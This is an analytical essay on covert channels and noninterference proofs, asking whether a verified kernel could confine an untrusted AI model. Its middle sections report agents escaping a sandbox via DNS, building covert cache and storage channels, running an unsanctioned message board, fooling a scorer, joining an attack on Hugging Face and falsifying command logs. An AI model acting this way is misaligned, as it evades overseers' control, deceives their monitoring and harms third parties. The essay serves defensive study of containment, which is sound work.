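# Covert channels and noninterference proofs: can a verified kernel stop an untrusted AI model from leaking information?

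## What is a covert channel, and why does an untrusted AI model raise the question?

A covert channel is a path that a cooperating sender and receiver use to pass information, even though the system's designers did not intend it for communication. Two programs with no network connection and no common files can still signal to each other if one can make the other run slower. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s. For a long time they focused mainly on military computers that held secret and unclassified files side by side. Later work added a formal property called noninterference, which means that the actions of one part of a system make no difference to what another part can observe. Researchers have since proved a version of this property for the code of a real kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among the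 other programs.

This old problem now applies to AI models, because companies let them write and run their own code, often alongside other people's programs and with access to private data. Calling a model untrusted means assuming that it may be trying to leak data or coordinate with other models, whatever its actual dispositions. The question is whether a kernel with a noninterference proof can stop such a model.

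### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program, the "service", that somebody else owns. The service might pass the data to its owner. Access control, which determines who may read which file, can't prevent this because the service must read the data to do its job. A leak is also harder for the customer to notice than a wrong answer, because it usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a way to run any program, whoever wrote it, so that it could not leak. He did not require every program to still work under those conditions, and he accepted that one that tried to escape might get stuck.

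Lampson's list of leaks starts with simple ones. A service with a memory can store the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls. An AI assistant that kept notes from one user's session to the next could leak data the same way. The service can also write a file where the owner will find it, or send the owner a message. A less obvious leak is the service's bill, which the owner has to see and whose amount can encode something about the data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would be much harder. In the last leak on the list, the service varies how heavily it loads the machine, while a program the owner runs at the same time measures the changes in the machine's speed.

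Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would certainly prevent leaks. But a program needs the kernel (Lampson's "supervisor") for nearly everything, including processor time, and several of the leaks run through the kernel. So Lampson proposed to trust the kernel, confine every untrusted program that the service calls, and let the customer specify in advance everything outsiders can observe, from the bill to the load on the system. The kernel would then enforce that specification, if necessary by slowing the service down or issuing unneeded disk accesses. Where that is too inefficient, the kernel can limit the rate of leakage instead.

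All of this requires a full list of the channels, and in 1973 Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. A noninterference proof is probably best understood as a reply to that remark. It replaces the list with a single theorem about every path through the parts of the machine that the proof describes. The theorem does not rule out channels through the parts the proof leaves out, so Lampson's problem remains there.

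### Storage, timing and resource usage

Lampson used the word "covert" only for channels that work through side effects such as system load, and put storage channels in a separate class. Later writers call both covert. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value or status that the receiver can read. One such status is whether a file is open, which users see in the message "this file is in use by another program." Lampson gives an example, credited to A.G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, in a system that won't let one program write a file while another reads it. Two programs on that system can use three files to send bits without writing anything in them. The sender opens the first file to mean 1, or leaves it closed to mean 0, and opens the second to show that a bit is ready. The receiver tries to open the first, notes whether the system refuses, and opens the third to confirm receipt.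 The sender then closes the second file and the receiver closes the third, so that the next bit can be sent.

In a timing channel, the sender changes when, or how fast, something happens for the receiver. Two programs that take turns on one processor already have such a channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes how they can use it. The programs agree on a series of moments. At each one, the sender runs to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. The receiver can't run while the sender does, so it reads the bit by checking whether it got the processor.

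In a resource-usage channel, the sender signals through how much of a limited resource it uses. For example, the sender can fill a shared disk to mean 1 and delete its files to mean 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to save a small file. This category overlaps with the other two. If the receiver learns the bit from a "disk full" error, the channel is also a storage channel, and if it learns the bit from a slowdown, as in Lampson's example of system load, it is also a timing channel.

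Storage and timing channels differ in whether the receiver needs a clock. The three-file channel works without one because each side waits for the other, so no bit is lost even if either program stalls for an hour. The shared processor channel has no such handshake, and a receiver without a clock couldn't tell a 0 from nothing having happened yet. Gligor adds that replacing the handshake with a clock, or the clock with a handshake, turns one kind into the other, and that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between them. In an example from UC Davis lecture slides, the sender leaves a disk's reading arm near cylinder 139 or at cylinder 162. The receiver then requests data from cylinders 139 and 161, and the order in which the two arrive is the bit. This is a storage channel by the usual definition, but it becomes a timing channel if the receiver instead uses a timer to measure how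 long each request takes. Wray (1992) questioned the division because some channels don't clearly belong to either class.

The distinction between storage and timing channels is still used because they need different defences. The kernel keeps stored values, and a proof about its code can describe them. How long an instruction takes depends on the hardware, and the proof may not mention time at all. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) accept in *Time Protection* that taking away the receiver's clock works in principle, but they think it is infeasible outside extremely constrained settings.

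### Willing senders and unwitting ones

A side channel is the same kind of path, except that the sender leaks unintentionally. In the standard example, an attacker recovers someone else's encryption key by timing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share and that holds recently used data. The attacker has to align its measurements with the victim's work and filter out noise. A willing sender removes most of this difficulty because it can wait for the receiver, repeat itself and choose the clearest signal. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the covert channel as the worst case for how much information a path can carry.

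A defense against deliberate leaks also protects against accidental ones. A hostile program could leak on purpose anything that an honest program leaks by mistake, so if no program can signal over a path, neither kind of leak can happen there.

A system that prevents side channels can still have covert channels. Ge and colleagues knew of no side-channel attack over the memory bus on real hardware, yet two cooperating programs on different processor cores can use that bus as a fast covert channel. To confine code that might be cooperating, they had to assume that only one security domain (a set of programs and data that the policy treats as one unit) runs at any moment. For public clouds, they dropped this assumption because leaving processors idle would make the business unviable, and they aimed to prevent only side channels. That target is sensible when customers are honest and only want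 privacy from each other, but it is too weak for an untrusted model, which might cooperate with another program to leak information.

### Where the model runs

A language model produces text, and it acts on a computer only when other software carries out the commands in that text. This usually happens in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the commands can reach. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the model's actions. The model itself normally runs elsewhere, on servers with graphics processors. An untrusted model may therefore share hardware with somebody else in two places, and a kernel in the sandbox controls only one of them.

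Sandboxes also differ in how much they share. A container hides other processes and files from a program. But The Stack explains that a container still runs on the host machine's kernel, so an attacker who defeats that kernel can break out. A virtual machine is a software version of a whole computer with its own kernel, and special processor features help keep it separate from the host. Neither gives a program its own physical caches and buses.

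The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Its purpose is to enforce that policy even if all other software is hostile, so an untrusted model should run outside it. Gligor warns that a complete search for covert channels must include the hardware as well as the kernel, because processor instructions and registers can also carry signals.

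A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language, in which a computer program has verified every step. Readers don't have to rely on a person to check the steps, but they still need to know what the theorem assumes. For example, Ge and colleagues note that the proof of confidentiality for seL4, a small kernel for security-critical systems, ignores timing channels.

### Two threats

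In the first threat, a model sends out a secret it holds, such as a password or a customer's records. The receiver might be an ordinary program on the same physical machine that has its own route to the internet. In the second, two models coordinate even though their operator meant to keep them apart. For example, one might write code and the other review it, and they might agree to let a flaw through. Such coordination is no longer purely hypothetical. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents organised an attack over an unsanctioned message board, a far cruder channel than a cache.

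Both threats need a sender, a receiver, a resource they share, and a code they agree on, but they violate different policies. To prevent leaks, the operator usually wants a one-way rule that lets data enter the sandbox but not leave it. The receiver can then confirm each bit openly, through any input the model is allowed to read, so only the outgoing messages have to be covert. To prevent coordination, the rule must block communication in both directions, so the sender and receiver need either a covert path for the confirmations or a common clock to replace them.

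The agreed code requires two separate programs to know in advance that, for example, a busy processor at a certain moment means 1. A human author who plants both programs settles this beforehand. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that models may not have to, because agents that reason and share knowledge of the world can converge on what to signal without using the channel to agree on it. Game theorists call such obvious choices Schelling points, and two copies of the same model would presumably share more of them than any other pair. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it explains how models could choose a message better than how they would find a common cache line and rhythm. Of the four ingredients, the operator can count on controlling only the shared resource, and would use the kernel to do it.

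Closing covert channels is worth the effort only if the model has no easier way to leak information. Gligor argues that looking for covert channels is pointless in systems where users grant access to their own files at will, because a hostile program can pass on secrets through requests the system allows. A model with unrestricted internet access can also leak information without a covert channel, so a verified kernel becomes worth considering only once the operator has blocked the ordinary routes.

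### What a capable model changes

The hostile program of the 1970s was a Trojan horse, useful software with a hidden purpose. Its author had to know the target machine, pick a channel in advance and hope that nobody changed the configuration. A capable model can write its own sender on the spot, measure the machine it is running on, try another path if the first is noisy, and add error correction. Schroeder de Witt observes that this takes tool use, planning, scientific reasoning and software engineering, the same abilities people buy such systems for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents built a cache channel between virtual machines when asked to, which is some evidence that current models can do this. The large qualification is that, in most of the tests it describes, OpenAI pointed the agents at the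 channel or supplied the protocol.

Schroeder de Witt also argues that Lampson's fallback, limiting the channel's rate, may not limit the damage. A Trojan horse that leaks at random might need a long time to reveal anything damaging, but a model that understands the data can pick the most harmful fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, and that fact may fit in a single bit. He accepts that the classical reasoning still works where the harm is spread over many bits, and a large database is one example. Even a very slow channel is a concern for coordination, because "go ahead now" also takes only one bit.

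Defenders can also use capable models to look for channels before an attacker does. This helps, but they have to find every usable channel, because an attacker can leak information through any one they miss.

How much the sender's skill matters depends on the kind of defence. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets a message through any noisy channel, provided the sender has some effect on it, however faint. Defences that rely on noise, obscurity or the tedium of building a slow channel depend on the attacker lacking patience or skill, so they are weaker against a capable model. A noninterference theorem covers every program that could run in the confined domain, including those no human would have thought to write. A cleverer sender therefore gains nothing within the theorem's assumptions, although it is more likely to find places where they fail.

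## Have AI models used covert channels?

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI built covert channels through shared hardware when the company asked them to, in tests on purpose-built copies of its research infrastructure. Models also communicated without permission on the systems where OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models, but they did so through an ordinary piece of shared software. The models were running as agents, which work through tasks by issuing commands in a sandbox.

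### The October 2026 containment tests

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes how the company had its strongest models attack copies of its own sandboxes. Tom's Hardware reports that teams of agents aimed to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and exchange information with agents in other sandboxes.

In one test of communication between sandboxes, OpenAI asked agents to swap made-up secrets. The agents ran in separate microVMs (lightweight virtual machines) on shared physical hosts, with no network connection and no writable shared files. They exchanged the secrets through the processor's cache, with one agent affecting how long the other's memory reads took.

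They also communicated through how busy a shared storage device was, competition for processor time inside a shared container, and a cache of TLS certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. The cache belonged to the system that gives agents saved copies of web pages.

Of the four channels, only the processor-cache channel clearly depends on microarchitectural state, meaning the contents of caches, predictors and buffers that affect a processor's speed but not its specified results. What a kernel could do about a channel depends partly on what the kernel controls. It decides which program runs when, so in principle it could allocate processor time on a schedule that ignores what the programs do. But the processor mostly manages its own cache, and a certificate cache belongs to another program.

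OpenAI helped the agents by naming the channel or supplying a protocol in most of the communication tests, and by giving them the source code of its infrastructure, configuration details and documentation of potential vulnerabilities. Even so, most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit. *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент* (Antipov, 2026) reports one test where the agents did more themselves. OpenAI suggested a weakness, and the models turned it into a working channel, agreed on an encoding and exchanged information. This is decent evidence that the models can build a channel from a weakness they are given, but not that they would have found the weakness themselves.

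Giving the attacker this much help is a sensible way to test a defence, but it makes the results hard to apply to a model that starts with less help. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) across all three goals, so the total doesn't show how many were needed to build a single channel.

The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes an earlier cache channel between virtual machines, which human researchers built on Amazon's cloud. It carried more than 45 kilobytes per second, and they handled errors well enough to run SSH, a standard protocol for remote login, over it. The agents' channels may therefore have been slow more because of how they were built or OpenAI's particular set-up than because of any general limit on caches. According to The Register, an attacker in a public cloud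 must first get two virtual machines onto the same host, but a developer that runs many copies of a model on shared hosts may do this for the model.

The agents did not always need a covert channel. Some found flaws in widely used container and virtual machine software that let them break out of their microVMs and run code on the host. These were ordinary bugs, which programmers can fix and a proof of correct code aims to rule out. In the cache test, by contrast, the isolation software may have worked as designed. Ryan Orhan, a commentator quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly said that the two virtual machines still shared hardware, which was enough for a covert channel.

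### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI ran these tests after an agent escaped a supposedly closed environment. On 20 September 2026, a research model working on a search task found a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), the model asked the chatbot for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris". OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and other runs that involved its most capable models using tools. It resumed frontier training on 1 October, after 11 days.

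OpenAI's main change was to train frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of indexed and saved web material, where agents can practise browsing and using apps without touching real sites. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* adds that the offline world includes a message board, so agents that are meant to collaborate have an approved place to do it.

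OpenAI could not cut every outside connection, because its staff need some to run and monitor experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". Each weakness gave limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software and tightened network restrictions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company claimed that the agents found no route to the internet that "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim does not rule out every route, and it depends on the monitors working.

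OpenAI reportedly responded to the hardware channels by adding checks to its monitoring to spot attempts to communicate through them. Neither Huxiu nor Tom's Hardware mentions any step to stop separate sandboxes from sharing a processor. Stopping this sharing would remove the cache channel but leave more hardware idle.

The offline world protects much more against leaks to the outside than against coordination between agents. An agent gains little by passing a secret to its neighbour if the neighbour can't get it out either, but two agents that only want to coordinate don't need the internet. The offline world also gives them another shared resource, the certificate cache, which carried messages in the tests.

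### The July 2026 message board

OpenAI's agents set up their own message board without using any hardware effect. They sometimes had to install software packages. To let them do this without contacting the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, and gave many sandboxes the same credentials for it.

OpenAI traces the messages to May 2026 in its technical report on the incident. During a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and over time these grew into a message board. The agents built it without exploiting any vulnerability, because the shared credentials already let them write where others could read.

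OpenAI had chances to stop this. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an evaluation were using the store as an improvised message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. By early July, the agents had gained administrator control of the store, and their heavy use had made it unavailable. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads, restricted the requests agents could make, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory.

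*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to isolate them fully from one another. About 1,200 of them used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they were working together to fool the program that scored them. The attack grew out of this work, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer operated.

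At first, the package store leaked information unintentionally. Agents could see which packages others were installing, and this is how they noticed that other agents were running at the same time. Agents then used the store to communicate deliberately.

In a broad sense, the board was a storage channel in a service that OpenAI had provided for something else. But it required none of the skill needed for a cache channel, because the agents did not have to measure small delays or correct for noise. They wrote in something close to plain language and needed only the permissions for installing packages.

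The agents could do this because Artifactory was outside the individual containers but inside the barrier around the whole environment. OpenAI had isolated each container and controlled the route to the internet, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, nobody had explicitly designed Artifactory to keep its users apart. OpenAI's technical report lists the risks these controls were meant to address as unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into a model's network activity. The list does not include communication between sandboxes.

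A verified kernel in every sandbox would probably not have prevented the message board, because each message went over a connection that OpenAI had chosen to allow. An operator could close this path by giving each sandbox its own copy of the service. It could also treat the service as part of the trusted computing base and show that it isolates its users from each other, but that would be hard for a large commercial product. By August OpenAI had taken the simpler step of removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

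### Capability and propensity

The October tests are evidence of capability (what a model can do when asked), not propensity (what it tends to do unasked). A few successes are enough to show that current models can send information through a processor cache, but the tests show much less about how reliably models can do it or how much help they need. The evidence is also OpenAI's account of its own tests. The company has some interest in presenting its cybersecurity models as powerful, but it was also admitting to holes in its containment, and the 2017 work makes the result easy to believe.

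A model that builds covert channels only when asked can still be dangerous, because the request may come from an attacker. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. That agent could pass data to a program on the same physical machine without producing any network traffic for a monitor to catch.

The evidence that models have communicated without permission through shared services is much stronger. OpenAI and the outside investigators both describe this communication in detail. Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, agreed its questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents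 they call "often-unreliable". These limits affect the more detailed counts and the account of the agents' motives more than the basic finding that the agents built a board and used it.

It is less clear how far this propensity extends to other models. The internal research model behind much of the July activity was trained while the earlier board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that the model's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. A model with a different training history might be less inclined to look for such paths.

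Schroeder de Witt suggests that models could converge on a way to signal without arranging it beforehand. The same history makes the July case weaker support for this, because those agents may have learned in training that Artifactory was a place to find others. The notes from May are somewhat better support, because one agent left a message for strangers and other agents came across notes of this kind. But the notes were in ordinary language, so the agents didn't have to settle on a secret code.

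OpenAI requested the channels in the October tests, and the main board in July ran through ordinary software, so neither episode is evidence that models have built microarchitectural channels unprompted. Models could still have done so. Wijk and colleagues note that the July agents also communicated in other ways, and that the data missed a small fraction of the activity. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though only as small-scale tests. However, an agent would have to write and run code to build a cache channel, and would probably reason about it in text first, so a reviewer with the full transcript would have a fair chance of noticing.

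The most likely explanation is that the agents didn't need a covert channel. A message board that any agent could join was far more convenient than a slow signal between programs sharing a processor. If operators close off shared services, hardware channels may be the easiest ones left. So the lack of unprompted cases so far is only weak evidence about how a model would behave in a well-sealed sandbox, the setting where a verified kernel would be worth having.

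## What does a noninterference theorem say?

A noninterference theorem states that nothing one group of programs does can change what another group observes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the classic definition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. It requires that deleting everything the first group did from any history of the machine would leave the second group's observations the same. Writers usually call the first group "high", after the high security clearances of military systems, and the second "low". In a sandbox, the untrusted model is high, and any program that could carry a message to the outside is low.

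### Deleting the high program's commands

Goguen and Meseguer describe a computer as a state machine. It is always in some state, and each command from a user moves it to the next one. A function called out gives what a particular user sees in a particular state. With some names borrowed from later writers, the definition is:

out(run(*w*), *L*) = out(run(purge(*w*)), *L*), for every *w*

Here *w* is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and run(*w*) is the state the machine reaches by carrying out *w* from its fixed starting state. Purge(*w*) is *w* without high's commands, and *L* is the low user. The left side is what low sees after the machine carries out *w*, and the right side is what low would have seen if high had never acted.

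The theorem is strong because it holds for every command sequence *w*. It covers any program that high could run, including one that chooses each command after seeing the result of the last, since that program still produces some sequence of commands. The property fails if the two sides differ for even one sequence, however little low learns from it.

The equation rules out influence only from high to low, so low may still influence high. To stop two models from coordinating, an operator needs the equation to hold in both directions, a policy that Goguen and Meseguer call isolation.

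### A disk quota that leaks, and its repair

A toy machine illustrates the definition. Two programs, High and Low, share a disk that starts empty and has room for one file. High's command "fill" takes the space if it is available, and "free" gives it up again. Low can "save" a file or "delete" it, and sees only the result of its latest command.

If High fills the disk and Low then tries to save, Low sees "disk full". If we delete High's command from the run, Low sees "saved" instead. The two sides of the equation differ, so the machine violates noninterference, and High can send Low a bit by choosing whether to fill the disk.

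Checking file permissions would not reveal this leak, because Low never opens High's file. The bit travels through the kernel's internal record of free space. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes a similar weakness in the Bell and La Padula model, an influential set of access rules from the 1970s. That model restricted flows through the objects it listed, but it did not list the kernel's own tables, so two of its sample operations allowed leaks.

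Giving each program its own one-file quota fixes the problem. Whether Low's save succeeds now depends only on whether Low already has a file, and only Low's commands can change that. Deleting High's commands from any sequence does not change any of Low's results, so the equation holds for every *w*. Low gets the same results as it would with a disk to itself. Rushby had already built a verification method on that idea in *Proof of Separability* (1982). The method requires each user's view of the shared machine to match what a private machine could provide.

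Now suppose the machine also has a clock, and Low sees the time next to each result. Filling the disk takes five ticks because it writes a large file, while every other command takes one. If High fills its quota and Low then saves, Low sees "saved" at tick 6. Without High's command, Low would see it at tick 1. The repaired machine therefore violates noninterference again, although the quotas still work as intended.

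Both results are correct. The first theorem holds for a machine whose users see only "saved" and "disk full". Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the function out contains all the information the system gives its users. They acknowledged that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways. A real computer has a clock, or something that can serve as one, whether or not the formal model includes it.

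### When deletion is the wrong comparison

The clock example shows a real leak. If High gives the command "free" instead of "fill", Low's save finishes at tick 2 instead of tick 6, so Low can tell which command High gave even if it knows that High always gets one turn. Deleting a command is a stricter test, because it also deletes the time the command took. Even a harmless command from High then counts as interference if it makes Low wait.

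The objection does apply to a machine that stretches every High command to five ticks. Low then finishes at tick 6 whichever command High runs, so Low learns nothing if High always takes its turn. The equation still fails, because the purged run ends at tick 1. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues accept that purging makes less sense when everybody knows a fixed schedule in advance. For such systems they suggest a weaker property, nonleakage, which compares two runs that have the same sequence of events and differ only in the secret data.

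Nonleakage also covers secrets already in the starting state, which the 1982 definition misses. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Goguen and Meseguer's approach assumes that the starting state holds no sensitive information, so secrets arrive only through commands. Both runs in the purge equation begin in the same state, so a machine that showed Low a password stored there would pass, as long as High's commands did not affect what Low saw. This matters for an AI model, which may have a customer's records in its sandbox before it does anything.

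Murray and colleagues combine the two ideas in a property called noninfluence, adapted from work by von Oheimb. The two runs may start from different states, provided those states look the same to Low and to everyone whose information is allowed to reach Low. They may also execute different commands, provided the command sequences are identical after purging. Low's view must still be the same at the end of both runs. This is the version to look for if the model starts with a secret and can also choose what to do.

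### Why one run cannot show a leak

A single run, such as the one in which High fills the shared disk and Low sees "disk full", is not enough to tell whether the machine leaks. If the disk were broken and refused every save, Low would have seen "disk full" anyway, so the run would be harmless. The evidence of a leak is a difference between what Low sees in this run and what Low sees in the same run without High's command.

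Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, turned this observation into a general theory. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs belongs to the set. For example, if a rule forbids a program from writing to the network after reading a file, a monitor watching a single run could catch a violation as it happened. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of runs, so all of a system's possible runs have to be judged together. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time across all runs is another, because whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on the response times in the other runs.

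Even a complete log of what a model did in one run can't establish noninterference, because the log doesn't contain the other runs that could have happened.

Two runs are always enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider use the term 2-safety for hyperproperties that a pair of finite runs can refute, where nothing either run does later could undo the violation. Goguen and Meseguer's definition fits this category when the systems under comparison are all deterministic, meaning that the same commands always give the same result. Some policies need more runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into *k* shares, and anyone with all of them can rebuild it, the rule that the system must never reveal all *k* across its runs may take *k* runs to refute.

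Because two runs are enough, a proof can put two copies of a program side by side and treat them as one larger program. Computer scientists call this self-composition. Take the code for Low's save on the shared disk, where *h* and *l* are the numbers of files that High and Low have stored and *r* is the result:

if *h* + *l* < 1 then *r* := "saved" else *r* := "disk full"

The second copy is identical except that its variables are *h′*, *l′* and *r′*. The proof assumes that *l* = *l′*, since both copies must start out the same for Low, and must show that *r* = *r′* for any values of *h* and *h′*. If Low stores nothing in either copy, *h* = 0 gives "saved" and *h′* = 1 gives "disk full", so the proof fails and produces the pair of runs that reveals the leak. With separate quotas, the test becomes *l* < 1, which no longer includes High's variable, so the two results must be equal.

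Because "*r* = *r′* at the end" is an ordinary property of the combined program, existing methods for ordinary properties can check it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same technique works for any number of runs, with *k* copies instead of two. Another approach is to change the logic used to state the property. Standard logics can refer to only one run at a time, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extends them so that a formula can compare several.

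However, comparing final results can miss a leak. A program that loops forever when a secret bit is 1 and finishes when it is 0 never produces two different final results, but Low could still learn the bit by noticing that no answer had come. A stricter definition forbids this, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it is no longer a safety hyperproperty, because you can't tell from any finite part of a run that the run will never end. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every call to the kernel has already been proved to finish.

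### Reducing the proof to single steps

A kernel can receive infinitely many sequences of commands, so nobody can check the purge equation one sequence at a time. The standard method is an "unwinding theorem", which replaces the claim about whole sequences with checks on individual commands. Rushby's 1992 version, based on an earlier one by Goguen and Meseguer, starts with a decision by the person doing the proof about which states look alike to Low. Three conditions must then hold:

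- Output consistency: if two states look alike to Low, Low gets the same output in both.
- Local respect: a command from High leaves the machine in a state that looks, to Low, like the one before.
- Step consistency: if two states look alike to Low and the same command runs in both, the resulting states also look alike to Low.

These conditions imply the purge equation by a short induction. The full run and the purged run start in the same state. If the next command is Low's, it happens in both runs, and step consistency keeps the two states looking alike to Low. If the next command is High's, it happens only in the full run, and local respect keeps the states looking alike to Low. The final states therefore look alike to Low, so by output consistency Low sees the same thing in both runs.

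For the machine with separate quotas and no clock, two states look alike to Low if Low has the same file space in use and has seen the same latest result in both. All four commands pass the check, because High's two commands change neither of these items and Low's two commands use only these items.

The proof fails for the shared disk however one defines Low's view. Suppose two states look alike to Low whenever Low's latest result is the same in both. An empty disk and a disk that High has filled can then look alike, but "save" gives different results in them, which breaks step consistency. If Low's view also includes whether the disk is full, High's "fill" command changes that view, which breaks local respect.

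A failed attempt does not prove that the machine leaks, since the person doing the proof may have chosen the wrong notion of "alike". Rushby also proved a converse, that for every machine that satisfies the purge definition, some notion of "alike" passes all three checks. Finding that notion for a real kernel may still take a lot of work.

Unlike in the toy machine, commands in a real kernel aren't labeled with their owners. When a program calls the kernel, the kernel identifies the caller by looking up which program is currently running. Murray and colleagues therefore let the owner of each event depend on the state, and treat the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, as a separate security domain. The scheduler may influence every other domain, since a program can tell that it is running, but no other domain may influence the scheduler. Otherwise High could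 signal by working or staying idle, as in Gligor's example of two programs that share a processor.

### Flow through a named intermediary

Total separation is often the wrong policy. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Readable messages enter a part called Red, and encrypted ones leave from another called Black. Message bodies must pass from Red to Black through an encryption unit, Crypto. The address information has to stay readable, so it goes through a separate unit, Bypass. The policy allows information to flow from Red to Crypto and Bypass, and from each of those to Black, but never directly from Red to Black. Such a policy is called intransitive because it allows information to flow from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C.

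The original purge definition can't express this. If the policy forbids Red from interfering with Black, deleting everything Red did must leave Black's view unchanged, so Black could never receive a message from Red, even indirectly. If the policy permits Red to interfere with Black, it also allows them to communicate directly. The original definition makes sense only for transitive policies, and Rushby proved that every such policy amounts to a scheme of clearance levels like the military one.

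Haigh and Young solved the problem in the 1980s with a rule that deletes fewer actions. It keeps an action by Red if a later action by an intermediary could have passed on its effects. Suppose Red submits message 1, Crypto runs, Red submits message 2, and Black then reads its output. The rule keeps message 1, because Crypto ran after it, and deletes message 2. Black's output must be the same as if Red had never submitted message 2. Longer chains of intermediaries work the same way, provided the policy allows every link and the actions happen in the right order.

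The single-step checks must change too. Ordinary step consistency requires that what Black sees next depend only on what Black could see before. An intermediary that reads two registers, adds them, and puts the sum where Black can see it breaks that rule, even though the policy allows the flow. Rushby's weaker condition lets Black's new view also depend on whatever the acting domain can see. He had a computer check the proof of the resulting theorem. This was sensible because Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at intransitive policies was wrong, and he thought Haigh and Young's version of the unwinding theorem was probably wrong too.

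Murray and colleagues report an argument by van der Meyden that the definition is too weak for some intransitive policies and permits flows that it should forbid. Van der Meyden also showed that Rushby's single-step checks are enough to prove some stricter definitions. A proof that uses those checks may therefore guarantee more than the weaker definition requires.

An operator who wants a model's work to leave the sandbox only through a filter needs an intransitive policy. The theorem would guarantee that, within the modelled system, no information bypasses the filter. It would not limit what the filter lets through, and Rushby treats specifying the intermediaries as a separate problem. Noninterference also does not measure how much information a model could hide in approved output.

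### The refinement problem

People who verify a kernel usually prove security for an abstract specification rather than directly for the code. They then prove refinement, which means that every behaviour of the code is one that the specification allows. Murray and colleagues found that reasoning about the specification of the seL4 kernel took about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about its code. For an ordinary property, this approach is sound. For example, if the specification allows no run that writes to the network after reading a file, then no run of the code does so.

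The approach can fail for noninterference. Suppose the toy disk's specification says only that "save" returns either "saved" or "disk full", and leaves the choice to the programmer. Low could then see either result whatever High does, so neither result tells Low anything about High. But the leaky shared disk is a valid implementation of this specification, because it always returns one of the two permitted results. It chooses between them by checking whether High has filled the disk.

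Clarkson and Schneider give an even smaller example. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and its specification doesn't determine which, so an observer can't infer the secret from the output. A system that always outputs the secret bit also meets that specification, but it reveals the secret. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. It arises because a programmer may settle an open choice in a specification by any rule, including one that uses the secret, unlike a coin toss, whose odds are fixed and don't depend on the secret.

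One response is to blame the specification. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes the computer scientist Bill Roscoe, who thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. This seems right for a specification that someone will later turn into code. If the specification leaves open a choice whose result Low can see, the code may make that choice in a way that leaks information, so a definition that counts the choice as harmless relies on a decision that nobody has made yet.

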